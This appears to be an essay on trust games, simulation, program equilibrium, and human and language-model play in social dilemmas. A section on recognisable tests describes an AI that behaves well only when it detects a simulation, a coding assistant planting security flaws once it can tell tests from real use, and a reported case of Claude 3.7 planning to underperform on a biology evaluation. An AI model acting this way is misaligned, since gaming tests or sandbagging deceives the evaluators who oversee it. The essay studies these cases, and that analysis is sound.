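Simulation makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice is certain that Bobble will betray her, she expects a simulation only to confirm this, so she walks out without paying for one. Bobble then gains nothing by switching to an honest AI, because Alice never simulates it.

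This equilibrium can survive even if Bobble is sometimes honest. If Bobble would cooperate with probability k, simulating it is worth 25k - 7 to Alice, so she still prefers to walk out if k is below 0.28. At a lower price she would simulate at smaller values of k, but if betrayal is certain she has no reason to pay anything.

In theory, Bobble could solve this by paying Alice slightly more than the simulation costs. Simulating would then be her best option whatever she believed, and Bobble would do best by cooperating. But in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues doubt that the subsidy would work in practice, because Alice would be tempted to do a careless analysis and keep some of the money.

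### When simulation helps and when it harms

The 2023 paper defines a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game if the second player could publicly commit to an act. It proves that if simulation is cheap enough, every such game has an equilibrium in which the first player sometimes simulates and both players do better than in any equilibrium without simulation. In this equilibrium, the second player mostly does what she would have committed to, and she deviates less often as the cost of simulation falls. The theorem assumes that when two replies are equally good for the simulator, they are also equally good for the other player.

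Outside this class, simulation can harm either player or both. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it can only help the simulator. For example, if one player wins by guessing the number the other picks, the picker would prefer that nobody could simulate her.

More surprisingly, the option to simulate can harm the player who has it. In this game, the row player is the potential simulator, and her payoff comes first:

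| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the column player whatever the row player does. The row player therefore chooses down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. If she can pay a small amount to simulate him, there is also an equilibrium where he nearly always plays right, knowing that she will play up whether she sees this or just expects it. She then gets about 1 and he gets 2, so her ability to simulate him gives him the advantage of a leader who can commit. Refusing to simulate him doesn't help her, because up is still her best reply to right.

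In an example about privacy, cheap simulation leaves both players worse off. Two people can start a business that would earn them 100 each. The second would keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the first would almost certainly guess wrong and go to jail if he tried to steal her money, so he leaves it alone and they work together. If he could cheaply simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so neither would earn the 100.

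In other games, both players prefer simulation to have an intermediate price. If one player would be treated unfairly without any checks and the other under constant checks, each may opt out unless simulation is available at a cost. Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether simulation will benefit both players is computationally hard in general, but it becomes easy when simulation is cheap and the game has no tied payoffs.

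### When the second player can toss a coin

In Alice's game, a simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do, even if it chooses at random. The 2024 paper considers simulations that reveal only the probabilities. With such a simulation, Alice could learn that the AI will choose by tossing a coin, but not how the coin will land.

This destroys the trusting equilibrium in the ordinary trust game. Suppose Alice and Bob get 20 each if his robot cooperates, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100 if it betrays her, and simulating costs 2. Bob prefers a robot that cooperates 99 percent of the time to one that always cooperates, provided Alice would still trust it. By the same reasoning, he can lower the rate to 100/120, or about 83 percent, where she is only just willing to trust. At that point trusting gains her nothing on average, so she can't recover the fee and won't pay it. Without simulation,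 Bob does best with a robot that always betrays, so Alice walks out.

Bob, like a second mover who can commit to randomising, tries to keep nearly all the gains from trust. But a first mover who has to pay to see the commitment needs some of those gains to cover the cost. Kovařík and colleagues consider games where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing and never picks a response when another would be better for both. They prove that in any such game, this kind of simulation can't produce an equilibrium that is better for both players.

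Trust can return if Alice has a cautious option that the robot can't distinguish from full trust. Suppose she can keep her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. This partial trust earns Alice and Bob 10 each if the robot cooperates, while betrayal costs her 25 and earns him 25. If the robot cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time, she prefers partial trust to full trust. Bob earns much more from full trust, so he doesn't want to go below that rate. At 88 percent, full trust is worth about 5.9 to Alice, enough to pay for a simulation.

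In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88 percent robot 92 percent of the time and one that always betrays 8 percent of the time. Alice simulates the robot about 31 percent of the time, and then trusts the first robot fully or walks away from the second. When she doesn't simulate, she partially trusts whichever robot she gets. Her expected payoff is about 3.4 and Bob's is about 17.2, so both do better than if she had walked away.

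Partial trust helps because it offers Alice a better ratio of gain to loss, 10 to 25 instead of 20 to 100. An option that reduced both in the same proportion would not help. The general theorem also requires Bob's payoff from full trust to be high enough that he wants to keep earning it. This weaker form of simulation can also help when players face problems of both trust and coordination. Unlike exact prediction, it would let the business partner with the savings account protect herself by choosing her password at random.

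### Players who can read each other

Kovařík and colleagues compare their games with two older theories in which prediction is free. In Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's theory of translucent players, each player settles on a strategy, but others may notice if she decides to change it. Suppose the second mover in the standard trust game intends to repay, but if she decided to betray, the first mover would notice with probability v and stay out. Betraying is then worth 2(1 - v) to her, so she does better by repaying if v is above one half.

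This is lower than the two-thirds accuracy needed when the first mover can misjudge both honest and dishonest players, because here he never mistakes an honest player for a dishonest one. It equals the rate at which he simulates in the standard game. A betrayer has an even chance of being detected in both cases, but a translucent player reveals herself without anyone having to pay.

The other theory is program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players might submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither can gain by submitting anything else, because the other program would then defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and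 Conitzer, 2024) reports that Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, provided that each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them to.

When players in the standard trust game can read each other's programs, the possible outcomes include repaid trust, with payoffs of (1, 1), no trust at all, and trust repaid only half the time, with payoffs of 0 and 1.5. Reading each other's programs therefore makes trust possible but doesn't determine how the players should share the gains.

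Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are also fragile. If two people write slightly different versions, the programs defect against each other despite having the same purpose. A sturdier program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and two such programs cooperate with each other. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opaque program such as a large neural network.

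Simulating the other program is more practical, although two programs that simulate each other may never finish. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates immediately and all the others copy it. If ε is 0.1, there are nine nested simulations on average, and the program cooperates only one time in ten against a program that always defects.

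Simulation doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulates two others, the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they agree on when to stop simulating. Simulation can then support nearly everything that Tennenholtz's programs can, but without the shared randomness it can't support some of his equilibria.

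Alice could also do better if Bobble's AI could read her program, even if she still had to pay 7 for each simulation. Suppose the AI were set to cooperate only if her program simulated it before trusting. Blind trust would then cost her 100, so she would always simulate, and Bobble would always cooperate because betrayal would earn nothing. Alice would get 18 instead of 16.25. She does worse in the original game because Bobble can't see whether she will skip the simulation to save money.

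### Language models as readers

For a long time, programs were poor at analysing each other. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code, but the three best entries ignored it and played at random. Language models can now do much of this analysis.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time with the strategies' names removed, and 84 percent of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. These are overall success rates, so they don't show that a model recognised cooperators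 and defectors equally well, as the definition of reading accuracy requires.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model write and rewrite programs over ten rounds, and the programs could read each other's code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, the model relied more on what it had learned from earlier rounds. Transparent code didn't reliably favour cooperation in simulated evolution based on the results. Cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their own score took over.

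Glass replaced code with plain English. Each of nine strategies was a short document explaining when to share a sum of money with another player and when to keep it all. A language model read both players' documents and decided what the first player's strategy implied. The most successful strategy shared with exactly those who would share with it. The two least successful were always sharing and, in last place, always keeping the money. Two other models agreed with at least 96 percent of the decisions.

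Some of this success depends on the set-up. Receiving a share was worth about five times what it cost to give one. When two players each share only if the other would, sharing and refusing are both consistent, and the players shared because the judging model settled on that outcome. As in Alice's game, there is still an equilibrium without cooperation, because if everyone else always keeps the money, no strategy earns more than doing the same.

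Glass concludes that followers of functional decision theory do better in such games than followers of CDT, because a follower of CDT would take the money in each separate decision. But a follower of CDT who writes her document before anyone reads it would write a conditional strategy too, for the same reason that she would take the pill that makes her repay.

None of these experiments charged for reading. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of helping language models cooperate, including contracts and repeated play, but did not test paid simulation. These studies therefore don't show whether models would check as often as the theory predicts, or whether they would reach the trusting equilibrium at all.

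### False code and recognisable tests

Alice needs to know that the AI she simulates is the one that will manage her money. Bobble could give her false code, or change the real code after she has checked it. Honest companies may also refuse to share their code because it contains trade secrets or private information. A contract could set a penalty for switching the code, but Alice would then be relying on enforcement as well as prediction.

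An AI that can recognise a simulation could behave well until it had her savings. The software in some Volkswagen diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and lowered emissions while they lasted. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) that a good test also requires the AI to forget whether it has already acted in a simulation, because otherwise it could work out that the next run was real.

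In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, releases it only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. Suppose the assistant wants to plant as many security flaws as possible. If it can't tell tests from real use, it must plant flaws at the same rate in both. Its best rate is about one task in 1,001, which gives it a 37 percent chance of passing and an average of about 3.7 flaws in real use. If it can always tell the difference, it passes every test and plants 10,000 flaws.

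The same paper includes an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. According to the documentation in one evaluation, a high score in biology would prevent the model's release. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers, then wrote that this looked like a test of ethical behavior and submitted the correct ones.

Alice can tolerate a few such failures. If the AI recognises a simulation 10 percent of the time and then pretends to be honest, a trusting equilibrium still exists, but Alice has to simulate about 93 percent of the time instead of 83 percent, and her expected gain falls from 16.25 to about 15.3. If the AI recognises more than one simulation in six, betraying her gives it a higher expected payoff than cooperating even if she simulates every time, so she has no reason to trust it, however little she pays to simulate.

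## How people and language models play sequential dilemmas

When strangers play a trust game for money, many first movers trust and many second movers repay. This doesn't refute causal decision theory (CDT), because an experimenter controls the money but not what the players want. A second mover who gives up money to repay may be using a different decision rule, or she may follow CDT and care about fairness. The most informative experiments change something that should affect repayment under one of these explanations but not the other.

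### Trust between strangers

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran the best-known trust experiment in 1995, with 32 pairs of players in its main version. Each first mover had $10 and could send any part of it to an anonymous second mover, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019, *Trust Games and Beyond*). *Epistemic Conditions and Social Preferences in Trust Games* (Gillies and Rigdon, 2008) reports that in this and two later experiments, first movers sent half their money on average and second movers returned slightly more than the first movers had sent. First movers therefore roughly broke even on the money they sent.

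*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) analysed 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Hiding the players' choices even from the experimenter made no significant difference, so people don't seem to be generous just to impress whoever is watching. They sent less to a simulated partner than to a person. A first mover who wanted only money would care about the chance of repayment, not who repaid him, so either people expect a machine to return less or some of what they send is a gift.

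James Cox measured generosity separately from trust and reciprocity. First movers sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 in a version where recipients could return nothing, so about 60 percent of what looked like trust did not depend on the hope of repayment. Second movers returned $4.94 on average in the ordinary game, but gave only $2.06 when they received comparable sums that nobody had chosen to send them. These figures suggest that generosity explains a good part of both players' behavior, but that first movers also respond to the prospect of repayment and second movers to having been trusted. The exact split is uncertain. A 2026 replication confirmed one finding but not a second, according to FORRT's *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

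First movers also dislike being betrayed, not just losing money. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser used a game that paid each player 10 if the first mover stayed out and 15 if he trusted the second mover and she repaid him. If she betrayed him, he got 8 and she got 22. By the trust threshold, he should trust her if the chance of repayment is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked first movers for the lowest chance of repayment at which they would trust, and asked other people the same question about a lottery with identical payoffs. People demanded a higher chance when a person would decide the outcome. This aversion to betrayal is a preference, so a follower of CDT could share it.

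### What second movers respond to

Gillies and Rigdon tried to separate selfishness, altruism and reciprocity by changing only what the players knew. In their game, both players got $10 if the first mover stayed out. If he trusted the second mover, she could take $25 and leave him $15, or take $40 and leave him nothing. She had to say what she would do if he trusted her, before learning whether he had.

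| What the players knew | Pairs | Second movers who chose to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Each knew only their own payoffs | 30 | 3% |
| The second mover also knew his payoffs, and knew that he didn't know hers | 50 | 22% |
| Both knew all the payoffs | 43 | 47% |

A selfish second mover would take the $40 in all three cases. An altruist needs to know what the first mover would get, so altruism can explain the rise from 3 to 22 percent. It can't easily explain the rise to 47 percent, because in both of those last two cases she knew both players' payoffs and chose between the same two outcomes. In the 47 percent case, the first mover also knew all the payoffs. He could see what he was risking and what she stood to gain, so she could reasonably take his move as an act of trust. Gillies and Rigdon conclude that some people are true reciprocators. Guilt about disappointing his expectations would produce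 much the same pattern, since he had more reason to expect repayment if he knew that both of them would gain from it.

In another version with 50 pairs, second movers chose only after their first mover had trusted them. Twenty-one first movers trusted, and 14 of their partners repaid. This two-thirds rate equals the trust threshold in this game, because a first mover who trusted gained $5 if repaid and lost $10 if not. First movers who trusted therefore did as well on average as those who stayed out.

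Repayment rose from 47 to 67 percent when players saw that they had been trusted. A selfish player should not respond this way under CDT, evidential decision theory (EDT) or an updateless theory. The simplest explanation is that real trust produces more gratitude than hypothetical trust.

### Centipede games and chess players

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran a centipede experiment in 1992. In their four-move version, the first player could take 40 cents and leave 10 cents for the other, and both amounts doubled every time a player passed. By backward induction, every game should end at the first move, but only about 7 percent of 281 games did. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain much of the behavior by assuming that about 5 percent of players were altruists who always passed. Even so few altruists give selfish players a reason to pass early on, as in the reputation model.

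Two later teams recruited chess players, who are used to working backwards from a future position, and got opposite results. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that 69 percent of chess players stopped at the first move, including every grandmaster. Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that only about 4 percent stopped there, none of them grandmasters. Levitt's team also gave their players a counting game that requires backward induction and in which players cannot gain by cooperating. Many solved it, but those who did were not systematically more likely to stop early in the centipede game.

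Skill at backward induction can't fully explain how people play these games. A player who can work out the selfish solution may still doubt that her opponent will follow it, or may prefer a larger total to a larger share. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's students stopped early much more often against chess players than against each other, which suggests that beliefs about the opponent matter a good deal. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, objects to assuming that chess players have common knowledge of each other's rationality, since nobody can check whether they do.

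Wang measured beliefs directly by having 120 students each choose a strategy in a three-move centipede game and predict their opponent's. The total payoff grew as the game went on for half of the students and was always 50 for the other half. The payoffs were set so that a player who wanted only money would need the same confidence in the other player before continuing in either version.

Both first and second movers more often made the most profitable choice, given their own predictions, when the total was constant than when it grew. If students just couldn't work out a best reply, a growing total shouldn't have made them do worse. Wang suggests that some players value a larger total for its own sake, and that others expect this of them. First movers were more likely to continue when the total grew, and more likely to predict that the second mover would too. I find Wang's explanation of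 play in the centipede game more convincing than a general failure of reasoning, although in both versions some players didn't make the most profitable choice given their own predictions.

### When players know the other's move

A selfish player who follows EDT may cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with someone like her, but only if she doesn't know his move. One who follows CDT would defect whether or not she knew his move.

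Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found roughly this pattern in an experiment. *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2025) reports that 37 percent of players in that experiment cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move, 16 percent when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 3 percent when they knew the other player had defected. A later replication found rates of 34, 16 and 9 percent, in the same order. A quarter of Shafir and Tversky's participants defected in both known cases but cooperated when they didn't know.

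Social preferences alone don't explain this, because someone who wants to reward cooperation should cooperate most readily when she is sure that the other player has cooperated. A mixture of generous and selfish players doesn't explain it either, since the cooperation rate under uncertainty should then fall between 3 and 16 percent. Preferences may still explain the difference between those two figures, because a selfish follower of either theory would defect in both cases.

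The match with EDT is limited. With the standard payoffs, if a player thinks that the other will do as she does with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m - 1 and defecting 2(1 - m). Cooperating is better only if m is above three quarters, which is a lot to assume about a stranger. Shafir and Tversky didn't think their participants reasoned this way. *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) attributes the result to a failure to think through consequences, and interprets choices in Newcomb's problem similarly. On this view, people easily see the case for defecting when they know the other's move, but lose sight of it when they have two possibilities to consider. Shafir and Tversky also described "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something they know they can't. Busemeyer and colleagues compare eight models that borrow the mathematics of quantum theory, in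 which thoughts about two possible moves can interfere with each other. These models describe the pattern but don't show that it is rational.

If players had lost sight of the consequences, making them think about the other player should reduce cooperation. Rachel Croson asked some players to predict the other's move before choosing their own. This cut cooperation from 77.5 to 55 percent in one experiment and from 62.5 to 42.5 percent in another. Someone already using EDT would have had the other's likely move in mind, so a request for a prediction shouldn't have made so much difference.

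In a sequential game, asking people to predict the other player's choice had the opposite effect. Mariana Blanco and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid both players 10 if the first mover defected. If both cooperated, they got 14 each, but if he cooperated and the second mover defected, he got 7 and she got 17. The share of first movers who cooperated was 28 percent when they weren't asked for a prediction and 55 percent when they first predicted how many second movers would cooperate. Their average prediction was 51 percent. A first mover who wants only money should cooperate if he thinks the chance that the second mover will cooperate is above 3/7, or about 43 percent, so at the average prediction cooperating had the higher expected payoff. In both kinds of game, thinking about the other player moved people towards the act that CDT recommends to someone who wants money.

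There is better evidence that people treat their own choices as informative. In an experiment by Jakub Tesar, 52 percent of players who had already made their own choice predicted cooperation, compared with 39 percent of those who made the prediction first. The players who chose first were also more likely to cooperate (65 percent against 42 percent). People who have just cooperated may infer that others like them will do the same. Or they may want to believe that they haven't been foolish, in which case the prediction justifies the choice afterward and didn't influence it.

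Busemeyer and colleagues also found that learning the other player had cooperated reduced cooperation, which seems to conflict with Gillies and Rigdon's finding that seeing trust increased repayment. The two games had different payoffs, so the comparison is rough. But people may feel that they owe less to a player who cooperates in a simultaneous game, since he hasn't made himself vulnerable to them in quite the way a first mover does.

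### Moving in turn over many rounds

Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, isolated the effect of timing with 540 participants, who each played 50 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In some groups the partners chose simultaneously, and in others one moved first. Each round had a fixed chance of being followed by another, so players could not reason backwards from a known last round.

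Suppose that in each round joint cooperation pays each player 40 and joint defection 25, while a lone defector gets 50 and a lone cooperator 12. After each round, the chance of another is one half. A player who always cooperates, with a partner who does the same, expects 80 in total. If she defects in the first round and both players defect from then on, she expects 75, made up of 50 from the first round and 25 from later ones. Cooperation can therefore last even between selfish followers of CDT, whether they move in turn or simultaneously.

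The simultaneous and sequential versions differ in how much confidence players need in each other. In the simultaneous version, a player has to be at least 72 percent sure that her partner will start by cooperating and continue as long as she does. In the sequential version, the second mover sees her partner's move before choosing, so she doesn't need to worry about cooperating alone. If the first mover understands this, he has less to worry about too.

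Ghidoni and Suetens compared six combinations of payoffs and game length. In three of them, a player in the simultaneous version needed to be 38, 72 or 81 percent confident that the other would cooperate, and moving in turn raised first-round cooperation by 38 to 41 percentage points. Moving in turn made no significant difference where simultaneous players needed little confidence, or where selfish players couldn't gain by cooperating. Altruism can't easily explain why the effect appeared in only some of the games, since the payoffs were the same in both versions. The result fits players who weigh the consequences of their acts but are unsure whether the other will cooperate.

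Preferences still mattered. In the combination where a selfish second mover should always defect, 18 of the 54 second movers who met a cooperator returned the cooperation more than half the time. A few people made most of the cooperative choices, which would have been spread more evenly if everyone had been making occasional mistakes. In three of the combinations where cooperation was clearly profitable, another small group made most of the defections.

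People also learn which partners to trust. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants, found that how often the partner repaid affected trust far more than any other factor it examined.

### How well people predict each other

In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can predict who will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, then each played the game privately with each of the other two. They also predicted each other's choices. About 81 percent of the players expected to cooperate did so, and 57 percent of those expected to defect defected. Overall, 74 percent of players cooperated.

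The predictions were right about 76 percent of the time, but predicting cooperation every time would have been right 74 percent of the time. Both figures exceed the two-thirds accuracy at which a disposition to repay becomes worth having in the standard trust game. The percentages imply that players correctly identified about 89 percent of the cooperators and only 40 percent of the defectors.

Suppose first movers in the standard trust game could read second movers this well, and trusted whomever they expected to repay. Someone disposed to repay would win trust 89 percent of the time and get 1 each time, for an average of 0.89. Someone disposed to betray would win it 60 percent of the time and get 2 each time, for an average of 1.19. A selfish person would therefore do better to remain untrustworthy, unless betrayal were worth less than about 1.5 times as much as repaying. In Parfit's hitchhiker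 case, where cheating gains comparatively little, the same skill would be more than enough to make trustworthiness the better disposition.

The first mover gains little from reading people either. He would average 0.50 by trusting only those he expected to repay, and 0.47 by trusting everyone. He might judge people more accurately if he knew them longer, but half an hour of conversation is already more than many one-off dealings allow. The conversation may have changed the players' behavior as well as revealing their character, since people often come to like those they talk to and feel bound by what they have said.

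### A test of resolute choice

Lotito (2007), in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, asked whether people carry out plans in the way McClennen recommends. Twenty-four students at the University of York planned their moves, as both A and B, in three games structured like the three-move centipede. The payoffs were tickets for a cash lottery. The students discussed the games in groups while Lotito taped the discussions, and played two rounds. In the table, a "cooperative plan" is one that aims at an ending better for both players than stopping at once.

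| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops at once | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 10 |
| B stops | 20, 45 | 20, 45 | 20, 45 |
| A takes the larger share on her second turn | 60, 25 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| A shares equally on her second turn | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Students who planned to stop at every turn, first round | 58% | 46% | 21% |
| Students with a cooperative plan, first round | 17% | 42% | 67% |
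| Students who planned to stop at every turn, second round | 71% | 63% | 29% |
| Students with a cooperative plan, second round | 0% | 17% | 42% |

Stopping at once is the sophisticated choice in all three games. Most students stopped at once in the first game, and several explained their choice by backward induction. By the second round of that game, nobody planned to cooperate. Most of those who had tried cooperating had met a partner who stopped. Giving up at that point is consistent with being resolute, because resolute players don't have to cooperate with people who won't.

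Ordinary caution explains much of the difference between the first two games. B gets 45 tickets if he stops. In the first game he risks losing 20 of them to gain 5, so he should continue only if he is at least 80 percent sure that A will share equally. In the second game he risks 5 to gain 5, so he needs to be only 50 percent sure.

The second and third games differ only in what B gets if A stops at once, which is 30 tickets in the second and 10 in the third. By the time B chooses, A has already passed up that ending, so the difference shouldn't matter to a B who considers only future consequences. Yet many more students made cooperative plans in the third game. A resolute B might take the difference into account, because in the third game the plan improves more on what he would have got if A had stopped at once. A grateful B might too, and some students said that A had already done B a favour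 by giving him the chance to get 45 tickets instead of 10.

A's resolve is tested most on her second turn, when she can take 60 tickets or keep only 50 and let B have 50. In the third game, a third of the students planned to continue and then share equally in the first round, and 17 percent planned to in the second. Judging by the taped discussions, they mostly wanted to reward B for his trust or to avoid wasting tickets. Hardly anyone spoke of keeping to a plan because it had been the best one to adopt. Because the experiment had only 24 students, who talked the games over together, it is better evidence about motives than about how common resolute choice is.

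### What language models say and do

Language models are trained on much of the literature on Newcomb's problem, and the strongest ones consistently favor one decision theory. When researchers asked models in 2026 which decision theory is correct, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory (FDT) 100 times out of 100. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was less consistent, but when it rejected CDT, it also usually chose FDT or updateless decision theory over EDT.

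The researchers wanted to know whether training could change such views. They had Kimi play Prisoner's Dilemmas with the standard payoffs against another copy of itself. In one version, two vendors each had to hold or cut their prices. In a sample from the start of training, Kimi worked out that cutting was better whatever the other vendor did. It then reasoned that an identical model reading the same instructions would make the same choice, and held its price.

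The training method was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well. For each prompt, Kimi produced 16 responses, and each one's score was its average payoff against the other 15. Suppose eight responses cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and scores (7 - 8)/15, or about -0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and scores 16/15, or about 1.07. The method strengthens responses that beat the group's average, so it favours defection. The same is true of any mix of cooperation and defection, even though 16 cooperators would score 1 each and 16 defectors would score 0.

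The scoring compared each response with others whose choices were already fixed, much as CDT compares acts. After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT is the correct theory. On a set of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. Each response was scored only on its own payoff, so social preferences can't explain why the training favoured defection.

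The experiment doesn't establish how strongly ordinary training pushes models towards CDT. The researchers chose a very simple setting where the effect would be easy to detect, and they think it may be much weaker and noisier when models learn from more varied dealings with each other. Developers might also be able to reverse it with further training.

A model's stated view doesn't reliably predict how it plays. Before training, Kimi cooperated more often in some wordings of the dilemma than in others with the same payoffs. Its stated views also depended on the question. After training, it said 18 times out of 20 that cooperating with a twin is irrational, which it had never said before. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many people favor FDT, recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it said no all 20 times. In its reasoning, it tended to come around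 to the view that cooperation was rational.

Even a model that always acted on its stated preference for FDT might betray a first mover who couldn't predict it. Kimi's training games were also simultaneous, so they are weak evidence of what it would do as a second mover after seeing the other player trust it.
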